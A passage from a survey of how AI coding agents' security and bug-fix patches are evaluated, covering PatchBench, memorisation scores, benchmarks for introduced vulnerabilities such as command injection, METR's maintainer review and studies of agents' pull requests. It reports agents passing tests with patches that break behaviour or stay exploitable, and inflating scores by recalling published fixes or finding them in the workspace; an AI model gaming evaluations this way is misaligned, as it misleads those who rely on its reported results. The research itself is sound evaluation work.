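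The other three checks, which Shen and colleagues call semantic, test whether the program still does its job:

- P + p must cause no sanitizer error on any input in B.
- For each input in B, the final output of P + p, such as a decoded value or a generated file, must match that of P + r.
- P + p must pass every project test that P + r passes.

A task counts as solved only if the patch passes all four checks. In the mruby example, the array assignment belongs to C and shows that the agent's patch is insecure. The text assignment whose first argument is an array belongs to B, and comparing outputs would reveal the wrong answer if the fuzzer produced such an input.

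### What the agents achieved

Shen and colleagues tested 11 combinations of agent and model without web access, with a budget of $5 a task, except for Atlantis, which had $20. The table shows six of the combinations and the average of all 11.

| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Passes the security check | Passes the semantic checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
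| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| Average of 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Counting a stopped crash as a repair inflates the average success rate from 45.3% to 83.1%, a factor of 1.83. The factor is 1.64 for Codex and 2.27 for OpenHands with GPT-5, so the usual check also changes how the agents rank. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranked fourth of the 11 at stopping the original crash but eighth by tasks solved.

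Codex's percentages correspond to 126 solved tasks out of 213. On 48 others it passed the security check but changed the program's behaviour, on 25 it preserved the behaviour but left the program open to related inputs, and on 14 its repair had both faults. Codex therefore broke programs more often than it left them vulnerable.

The inflation applies to bugs chosen because the crash occurs far from the cause. Only about 31% of the tasks in SEC-bench were like this, so the inflation factor is probably smaller for vulnerabilities in general, and the agents' true success rate is probably higher.

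Every agent failed the same 67 tasks (31%). Raising Codex's budget limit from $5 to $25 increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Atlantis and two other systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than general agents running the same models. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to fixed procedures that helped weaker models in 2025 but restrict stronger ones. For example, one component of Atlantis is allowed to change only one function.

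Some patches stopped the original crash but failed a later check. About half of Codex's 81 such patches were local guards that covered too few cases. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before it overflowed, but the same bad values then overflowed others. In assimp, which reads 3D model files, Claude Code prevented an overflow by rewriting a loop, but this changed the number of surfaces in the resulting model. In nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, Buttercup removed the crash by deleting the whole block that extracted details of encrypted connections.

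Without the comparison of outputs, the share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 percentage points higher on average. Shen and colleagues read all 18 of Codex's patches that failed only this comparison and found them all wrong. This is good evidence that correct patches were not being rejected, though it covers only one agent and one of the four checks.

### Near-copies of the developers' fixes

PatchBench moves and rewrites its bugs because Shen and colleagues suspected that agents were reproducing published fixes in SEC-bench. In one task, from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same condition as the developers in the same place, with a different error message and an extra comment. An exact comparison would miss the resemblance, so they designed a score called **DiffBLEU**:

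DiffBLEU = 0.3 × T + 0.3 × K + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × D

- T is the overlap in short sequences of symbols between the two patches.
- K is the same overlap with more weight on the language's keywords.
- S is the share of matching grammatical structure in the code around the changes.
- D is the share of matching data flow, meaning which values depend on which others.

T, K, S and D each range from 0 to 1. The score ignores comments, treats all text messages as alike and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones. If T and K are 0.9, S is 0.6 and D is 0.5, the score is 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.76, which is above the 0.75 threshold at which Shen and colleagues call a patch memorised. They set the threshold on 100 patches that three researchers had compared with the developers' fixes, then tried it on 100 more. It flagged no patch that the researchers considered different from the developers'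 fix, and 1.1% of the patches below the threshold were ones they considered similar to it.

They applied the score to SEC-bench patches from three models working alone and then inside agents. The models working alone received the vulnerable code but could not run anything. The agents had the whole project, the proof-of-concept input and the tools to test a patch.

| Model | Near-copies, model alone | Near-copies, in an agent |
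|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps a model recall the fix. But an agent that can read the project's code and test its patch is also more likely to arrive at the same fix independently, so the rise from 11% to 25% could also reflect better repair work.

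On PatchBench, the share of near-copies fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Remembered fixes would explain this drop, but PatchBench's bugs are also harder to locate, and about 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed a different place from the reference fix. A clearer test would give agents the same bugs with and without the rewriting.

Benchmarks have also treated similarity to the developers' patches as a sign of quality. *PatchEval* (2025), another benchmark for vulnerability repair, measures this similarity and also runs security and functionality tests in an isolated environment. The tests are better evidence, since a near-copy of the developers' patch can fail completely because of one wrong variable, and a good repair that takes a different approach can score low on similarity.

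### Errors that the reference program shares

PatchBench's checks depend on the reference patch, which the researchers wrote by hand. An input that triggers the error in both P and P + r belongs to neither C nor B, so the grader discards it. If the reference patch leaves part of a vulnerability open, an agent's patch is neither penalized for leaving that part open nor credited for closing it.

Official fixes often have such gaps. In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) wrote exploits for 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. For 40 of them, at least one exploit still worked after the official fix. One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A file in an archive could be named so that it was unpacked outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's full path began with the folder's path. For a folder called `/tmp/x/target`,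 the check accepted `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which begins with the same characters but is in a different folder. The developers closed the gap in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's name.

Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by checking whether each fix addressed the cause of the bug, which would probably have exposed some of these gaps but not all. Bugs that are still open have no reference fix, so for these they propose comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one, but this comparison would flag any behaviour that a good patch changes deliberately.

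Fuzzing also misses some faulty patches. Shen and colleagues read the patches that passed all four checks and found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's still left part of the cause in place. Counting these as failures would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%. The fuzzers run on the vulnerable program before any agent has patched it, so the saved inputs reveal an error introduced by the patch only if one of them happens to reach it. AutoPatchBench fuzzes the patched program, and a benchmark could fuzz both versions.

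The restriction to C and C++ comes from using sanitizers to grade repairs. The plexus-utils bug caused no crash or illegal memory access, and neither does running an attacker's database command or showing a user someone else's records. For such bugs, the grader needs an exploit that tests directly for the harm, for instance by checking for a file outside the permitted folder.

### Attacking a patch after it has passed

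Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote exploits of this kind for VulnRepairBench, their benchmark of 60 Java bugs and 41 bugs in C or C++. They kept 390 exploits hidden from the repair tools. The official fixes stop 324 of these, which measure whether a patch does as well as the developers' fix. The other 66 still work against the official fixes and measure whether a patch does better.

Each exploit has three possible outcomes: it works, the program blocks it, or the run is inconclusive because of a failed build or a timeout. An inconclusive run earns no credit. This avoids the error in the GenProg evaluation, where a patch that broke the test script could count as a success.

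The repair tool P2Patch uses one agent to patch the program and another to attack the result. Whenever the attacker finds a new exploit, the patching agent has to block that one too, for up to four rounds. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked the first exploit. The tool rejected exact repeats but did not check whether a new exploit was different in substance, so at most 41% of runs produced a distinct attack.

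The table compares P2Patch with a single attempt by Claude Code. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The figures are averages over the bugs, with zero for any bug the tool did not repair.

| | Single attempt | P2Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of the exploits that the official fix blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Blocked, of the exploits that survive the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Average cost per bug | $0.45 | $2.09 |

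The hidden exploits also exposed weak checks in existing tools. LoopRepair, which accepts a patch once it stops a single crashing input, reported success on 30 of 40 bugs. The hidden exploits could measure 39 of the 40, and LoopRepair blocked every exploit that the official fix blocks on only 10 of them. The developers of a rival tool ran this comparison, and the hidden sets contain only the attacks they thought of, from 1 to 14 per bug. The differences between tools are still informative because the developers fixed the sets before scoring and used the same ones for every tool.

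Automatic checkers need benchmarks too. *DeepDiff* (2026) tests a checker on 630 patches for known vulnerabilities. Of these, 134 are the developers' own patches or equivalent ones, and 496 are versions deliberately damaged with one to three small changes. The damaged versions are easy to make, and their labels are fairly reliable. But each starts from a repair in the right place, whereas agents often go wrong by patching the place where the program crashed, so a checker could do well on the damaged versions and still accept the agent's patch to mruby.

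## New vulnerabilities introduced by repairs of ordinary bugs

A patch for an ordinary bug comes with no proof-of-concept input, because any vulnerability it introduces did not exist before. Functional benchmarks such as SWE-bench therefore do not score a repair's effect on a program's security.

### Why ordinary tests miss a new vulnerability

Suppose a web application has a function that takes a file name from a user and counts the file's lines with the standard program `wc`. A user reports that `*.txt`, meaning all text files, produces an error.

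- The original code is `subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", name])`, which starts `wc` directly and passes the name as one argument.
- Patch G is `subprocess.run("wc -l " + name, shell=True)`, which sends the whole line to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands.

The shell expands `*.txt` into a list of files, so the fail-to-pass test succeeds, and a pass-to-pass test on `notes.txt` still succeeds. But the shell also treats a semicolon as the start of another command, so a user who enters `notes.txt; cat passwords.txt` now sees the password file. This vulnerability is called **command injection**.

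Developers have little reason to test for an attack that the old code already resisted. They also write tests for the code that their own fix changes, while agents often edit other code. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) compared ten agents' patches with the reference patches on SWE-bench Verified. The agent that solved the most tasks changed exactly the same files as the reference in 87% of its passing patches, but exactly the same functions in only 24%.

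An attack test would run Patch G on the semicolon input and check whether the second command ran. That is strong evidence, but somebody has to think of the attack. The check for new sanitizer errors that Shen and colleagues built into PatchBench doesn't require anyone to think of an attack, but it detects only faults that a sanitizer can report. A reviewer can ask who supplies the file name. Static analysis, the remaining method, takes little enough compute to run on thousands of patches.

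### What a static analyser's warning proves

**Static analysis** examines source code without running it. A simple analyser searches for risky patterns, such as `shell=True`. A more advanced one uses **taint analysis**, which follows data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a dangerous operation, and warns if nothing along the way makes the data safe. Comparing the warnings from before and after a patch shows which ones the patch added, and Patch G would add one.

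The warning does not prove a vulnerability. If the file name always came from a fixed list inside the program, no attacker could exploit Patch G. Analysers also miss real vulnerabilities, especially those caused by missing code, such as a check that the user is allowed to read the requested file.

Static analysers have high error rates on real projects. *Memoir* (2026) cites several studies in which more than half of the warnings were false alarms. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet and colleagues, 2024) ran five analysers on 815 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. The analysers missed 22% of the changes, and at least 76% of their warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability.

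Analysers are more accurate on narrower tasks. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used 41 rules aimed at particular weaknesses in generated programs, and a manual check of 40 outputs found one false alarm and two misses. *QASecClaw* (2026) reports that having a language model review the warnings removed 88.6% of the false alarms but reduced recall, the share of real vulnerabilities found, by 3.1%. That test used 2,740 purpose-written Java cases, which are probably easier to judge than code from a large project.

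Whether a study finds vulnerabilities can depend on the analyser it uses. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* used SonarQube and found no vulnerabilities in either the agents' passing patches or the reference patches. A larger study of SWE-bench patches used three other analysers and found vulnerabilities in patches from every source.

### Patches for SWE-bench issues

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for vulnerabilities in patches that two models and four agents wrote for SWE-bench issues. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote patches for all 21,294 issues in the training and test sets. GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, wrote patches for the 2,294 test issues. Both models received the issue and the files that the developers had changed. The researchers used published patches for the test issues from the agents OpenHands, AutoCodeRover, HoneyComb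 and SWE-agent.

1. They ran the analysers CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit on every changed file before and after the patch, and kept only new warnings.
2. They kept a file only if at least two of the three analysers gave new warnings in it.
3. One researcher read each remaining warning and discarded false alarms, along with warnings in tests and temporary scripts.

| Source of patches | Issues | Candidates after step 2 | Confirmed in step 3 | Issues affected |
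|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 185 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 195 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Llama 3.3 introduced about 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers did on the same issues, though only 0.6% of the issues were affected. GPT-5.4 nano introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Three issues accounted for most of OpenHands' 44 vulnerabilities, and its patch for one of them was more than 500,000 lines long. The scan included patches whether or not they fixed their bugs, so the counts do not show how many insecure patches would have passed the tests.

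The elevenfold ratio depends heavily on the second step. Before it, the analysers gave nearly equal numbers of new warnings for Llama's patches (1,440) and the developers' (1,398). The researchers later read 60 warnings that the vote had discarded and found six real insecure patterns, four of them in developers' patches. That sample is too small to estimate a rate, but if even 5% of the discarded warnings were real, the totals would be about 198 for Llama and 81 for the developers, a ratio of 2.4. A heavily edited file is also more likely to get warnings from two analysers.

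Llama's most common faults were command injection (79 cases), running text as program code (39), loading stored data in a way that can execute code (17) and letting a file name lead outside its permitted folder (14). In the quantum computing library Qiskit, it passed text from the user to Python's `eval` function, which runs its input as code, while the developers' version strictly filtered that text.

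"Confirmed" means that the researcher judged the threat plausible; nobody wrote an exploit. In one Django task, form validation failed because a sorting instruction ended up in the wrong part of a database query. The developers fixed this by removing the instruction, whereas OpenHands bypassed Django's query-building code and wrote the query by hand, inserting the column names directly into its text. Two analysers flagged this as SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. Column names in Django normally come from the application's own code, so an attacker could seldom control them. The case was still counted because the researcher assumed that attackers could control a function's inputs.

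The clearest warning sign was the number of files a patch touched. Llama's vulnerable patches changed 1.72 files on average, compared with 1.25 for all its patches, and the other systems showed the same tendency. Llama's vulnerable patches contained fewer lines than average, so longer output was not a sign of risk. Issues without code examples were negligibly more likely to lead to a vulnerable patch. Of the bug reports behind Llama's vulnerable patches, 40% stated the expected behaviour, but the researchers did not label the reports behind its other patches, so it is unclear whether that share is unusual. A project's size, complexity and number of contributors had no significant association with vulnerabilities.

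### Benchmarks that test function and security together

Attack tests avoid the uncertainty of warnings, but they need code for which the right attack is known. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found such code in the histories of Python projects. For each task, they took a change that had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before it and deleted the affected feature. The agent must write the feature again from a description that does not mention security. The functional tests come from the old version and the security tests from the fix. They kept only tasks where the old human-written code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests.

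The SusVibes benchmark has 186 tasks. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57.0% of them and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. One task was to implement Django's password check. When an account had no usable password, the agent's function returned immediately, whereas the secure version does a dummy calculation that takes as long as a real check. An attacker could use the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist. An ordinary test would still pass because the function correctly rejects the password.

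Newer agents write more working code, but most of it is still insecure. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, runs an extended version of SusVibes called the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. On this benchmark, the coding tool Cursor passed the functional tests on 84.9% of tasks with either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. It passed both the functional and the security tests on 24.0% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 11.2% with Claude. *Recall Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that some of Endor Labs' initial scores were too high because agents had recalled the published fixes or found traces of them in the workspace.

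Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested current models on 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The agents had no network access, and the security tests attacked the running program. The researchers then repeated the tasks for four models, adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions | Working and secure, with reminder | Insecure share, with reminder |
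|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 37.6% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 38.2% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 19.1% | 73% |

Claude Fable 5 had the best joint score without the reminder, 25.1%. With the reminder, three of the four models could write considerably safer code, while the share of working solutions changed by at most 3.2 points. Hints helped less in SusVibes, where the standard instructions already included a general reminder. Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its joint score only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

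The models did best at memory safety, where 34% of attempts were both working and secure, and worst at information exposure, where only 0.7% were. Any program should avoid illegal memory accesses, but which data to withhold depends on a policy that the task does not state. Some of the information exposure failures therefore resemble the false rejections that auditors found in SWE-Bench Pro. Failing Patch G would be fair, because no reasonable user wants a line counter to run an attacker's commands.

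*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), first released as SecureAgentBench, combines attack inputs with static analysis. Each of its 105 C and C++ tasks returns the agent to the point at which a developer introduced a vulnerability. A working patch counts as "vulnerable" if the known attack succeeds, and as "suspicious" if it resists the attack but adds a Semgrep warning. The best agent wrote working code on 46.7% of tasks, and working code that was neither vulnerable nor suspicious on 23.8%. The researchers read 120 flagged pieces of code and found that 11.4% were vulnerable, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions and 49.6% were harmless, which justifies the separate "suspicious" label.

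### Developers also introduce vulnerabilities

These joint benchmarks cannot show that agents write less secure code than people do, because their tasks come from places where a human had already made a mistake. On SusVibes, the original developers' code would score 100% for function and 0% for security, so an agent that avoids the vulnerability in a fifth of its working solutions does better than they did. The tasks also involve writing security-sensitive features, which ordinary bug fixes seldom touch. The 72% to 79% is therefore far higher than the rate we should expect from everyday repairs. The 0.6% from the SWE-bench study is probably too low for the model it measured, because analysers miss so many vulnerabilities.

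A fair comparison of people and agents requires both to do the same work, but *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that benchmark studies usually lack a matched human baseline. Chen, Huang and colleagues made one such comparison and found that agents' patches were suspicious in 4.9% of cases when compared with the code before the patch. The rate fell by nearly half, to 2.6%, when the patches were compared with the developers' version of the same change.

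Broader comparisons have produced mixed results. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found more high-severity vulnerabilities in AI-written code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) examined code that projects had adopted and found that the differences from matched human code depended on the programming language. Maintainers may have rejected the worst patches before they reached a project, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

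*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of agents' "silent" pull requests caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. A net figure hides changes that cancel out. Of these pull requests, 1.21% introduced one particular weakness and 1.10% fixed it. Pull requests that affected security were as likely to be accepted as those that did not, so maintainers were apparently not filtering for security effects. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and of code changes linked to known vulnerabilities, found that defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files where human review was shallow.

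## What maintainers said of patches that had passed the tests

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

### How the review worked

METR had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two were from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

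METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue, so the maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. METR removed stray debugging files and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the patch. The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes. If they requested changes, they gave the main reason, and they also rated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable, from 0% to 100%.

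METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, so an agent's score with the maintainers is the share of tasks on which its patch passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it.

### The human baseline

Maintainers also refuse good patches, because some of their standards are matters of taste. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so probably many of the refusals were over minor problems.

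METR then divided each agent's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

An agent whose patches maintainers accept on 34% of tasks therefore scores 0.34/0.68 = 50%. The automated score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated ones, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. If x is the average automated score and y the average share of tasks with an accepted patch, then x − y = 34.9 and x − y/0.68 = 24.2, so x is about 58% and y about 23%. The maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests and rejected about 61%, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR summarises the result as roughly half of the passing patches being unfit to merge.

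The size of the gap is uncertain because the baseline comes from only 47 patches. Given sampling error alone, the true human rate could be from about 55% to 80%, which would make the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so one person's strictness could explain much of the difference between them.

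The comparison also favours the human patches, because most had been reviewed and revised before the project merged them, and a maintainer might have recognised some. METR therefore does not present the study as an equal comparison of people and models.

### Why maintainers refused patches

The maintainers chose among three main reasons:

- The patch did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs.
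- It broke other code.
- Its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two reasons point to false acceptances, since the patch passed the tests but did not work. A refusal for poor quality does not, because SWE-bench's tests were not meant to check quality. The 61% is therefore not comparable with the PatchDiff audit's estimate that 11% of passing patches were incorrect.

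The mix of reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet's, although many more of its patches failed on quality alone instead of failing the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's patches were substantially weaker on quality than those from Anthropic's models.

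### Whether the gap is growing

The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated ones. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR included only the models that were leading at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

METR also expressed the results as **time horizons**. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

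| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The figures in the maintainers' column are imprecise because SWE-bench Verified has few distinct task lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. METR trusts the large difference between the columns but draws no conclusion about how fast the figures in either one are rising.

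The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better* concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It left out one model at a time and predicted that model's acceptance rate from the others. A constant rate predicted best, with a squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for a rising line. Five noisy points cannot support the post's conclusion, because a line fitted to four of them can easily predict the fifth worse than their average does, even when there is a real trend. The result also depends on the choice of models, since GPT-5's weak code quality lowers the later part of the series.

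### What the setting left out

Acceptance was harder in METR's study than in real work, partly because the agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches.

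Other features of the study made acceptance easier or the review less realistic. The maintainers did not require new tests, as projects often do, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. They also reviewed the patches without continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on each pull request), though METR told them the patches had passed a test-based grader. The issues were old, and the projects' standards may have changed since.

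The patches were also small. The human fixes in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The newest model in the maintainer study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode are designed to include maintainers' standards in the grading.

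### Correct patches among the failures

METR's method assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

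Much of the difference comes from how the samples were chosen. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, and such a sample contains a higher share of unfair tasks. Suppose 16 of 100 tasks have tests that reject every patch. An agent that writes correct patches for 30% of tasks will fail about 75, and only 5 of those failures (6%) will be correct patches. An agent that writes correct patches for 85% of tasks will fail about 29, and 14 of those (48%) will be correct. The same unfair tests therefore account for a much larger share of a strong agent's failures.

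The two studies also differ in that OpenAI judged whether a task's tests were fair, regardless of any particular patch, while METR counted only actual patches that were valid despite failing the tests. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. It found one such case in 27, so the true rate could be as high as 19%.

Even a much higher rate of wrongly rejected patches would not close the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions. If the tests wrongly rejected every patch on 16.4% of tasks, the share OpenAI's audit found flawed, and maintainers would have accepted patches on those tasks as often as on others, they would have accepted agents' patches on about 27% of tasks instead of 23%. The adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 18.

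### Agents' pull requests on public projects

Maintainers also judge agents' patches outside experiments. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, the dataset that most studies of these decisions use. It contained 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened on GitHub by June 2025, more than 400,000 of them from OpenAI's Codex. In popular projects, maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's.

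*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used a later version of AIDev to follow pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. The merge rates below are calculated from its counts, and the last column covers the 90 days after each merge.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median lines changed | Merged pull requests marked as reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 63 | 6.1% |
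| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 76 | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76.4% | 52 | 11.5% |

These rates cover all kinds of work. For bug fixes alone, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that projects merged 65.0% of them, with rates ranging from 42.4% for Copilot to 81.6% for Codex. Another 21.8% of Copilot's fixes were still open, so its final merge rate may be higher.

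A merge rate measures more than the quality of the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that characteristics of the submitter were the strongest predictors of a merge, for both people and agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that maintainers accept changes to documentation and build settings more readily than changes to a program's behavior. Rejection is also weak evidence that a patch is faulty. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites another in which abandonment by reviewers and duplicate work were among the main causes of rejection.

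*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had written for the same projects without an agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those merged, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the others needed no revision, so maintainers accepted about 46% of all the agent's pull requests and 53% of all the others as submitted. Nearly half of the revisions to the agent's work involved bug fixes, and about a quarter involved code style.

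These acceptance rates are consistent with METR's lower ones. Developers who use an agent can discard its bad attempts before submitting anything, choose tasks that suit it and revise the result after review. METR's maintainers saw one attempt per task, and the tasks were not chosen to suit the agent.

Some pull requests were merged without review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Review seems to be becoming more common, since *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the human rate of 14%. Agents' pull requests still had a shorter median time to merge than humans' in every month studied. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human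 review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents, perhaps because Claude Code's were much larger.

### What happens after a merge

A merge shows that someone accepted a change into a project, but not whether users will later find bugs in it or how much work developers will need to modify it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, in which being merged was a poor guide to the quality of the code afterwards.

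Reverts are the most visible sign of a bad merge. In Kraishan's data, Codex's pull requests were marked as reverted about half as often as people's, and Devin's were marked somewhat more often than people's. Kraishan marked a pull request as reverted if the message of a later commit to its most-changed file mentioned a revert. This method can count the reversal of someone else's change to that file, and it misses code that developers rewrite without mentioning a revert.

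Takerngsaksiri and colleagues linked each merged pull request to later fixes in the same files within 30 days, then used human reviewers and a language model to check whether each fix corrected the original change. Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests (74 of 2,012) and 2.34% of people's (95 of 4,063) needed such a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39. The method misses faults that surface after 30 days and fixes made without a pull request, so the absolute rates are probably too low.

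Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to a year. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but they made corrective changes to agent lines 49% more often. By 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agent lines and 2.7% of the human lines. The maintenance rate of agent code relative to human code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This is an association, and projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways.

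The measured rate of corrections to agent code depends on how researchers classify later changes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests and reran several published methods on them. Agent lines received corrections at 0.68 times the human rate when commits were classified mainly by keywords and at 1.37 times when a language model classified them, but neither difference from the human rate was statistically significant. After adjusting for the classifiers' errors, Rahman and colleagues found that about one in four changes fixed a defect, for both agent and human code.

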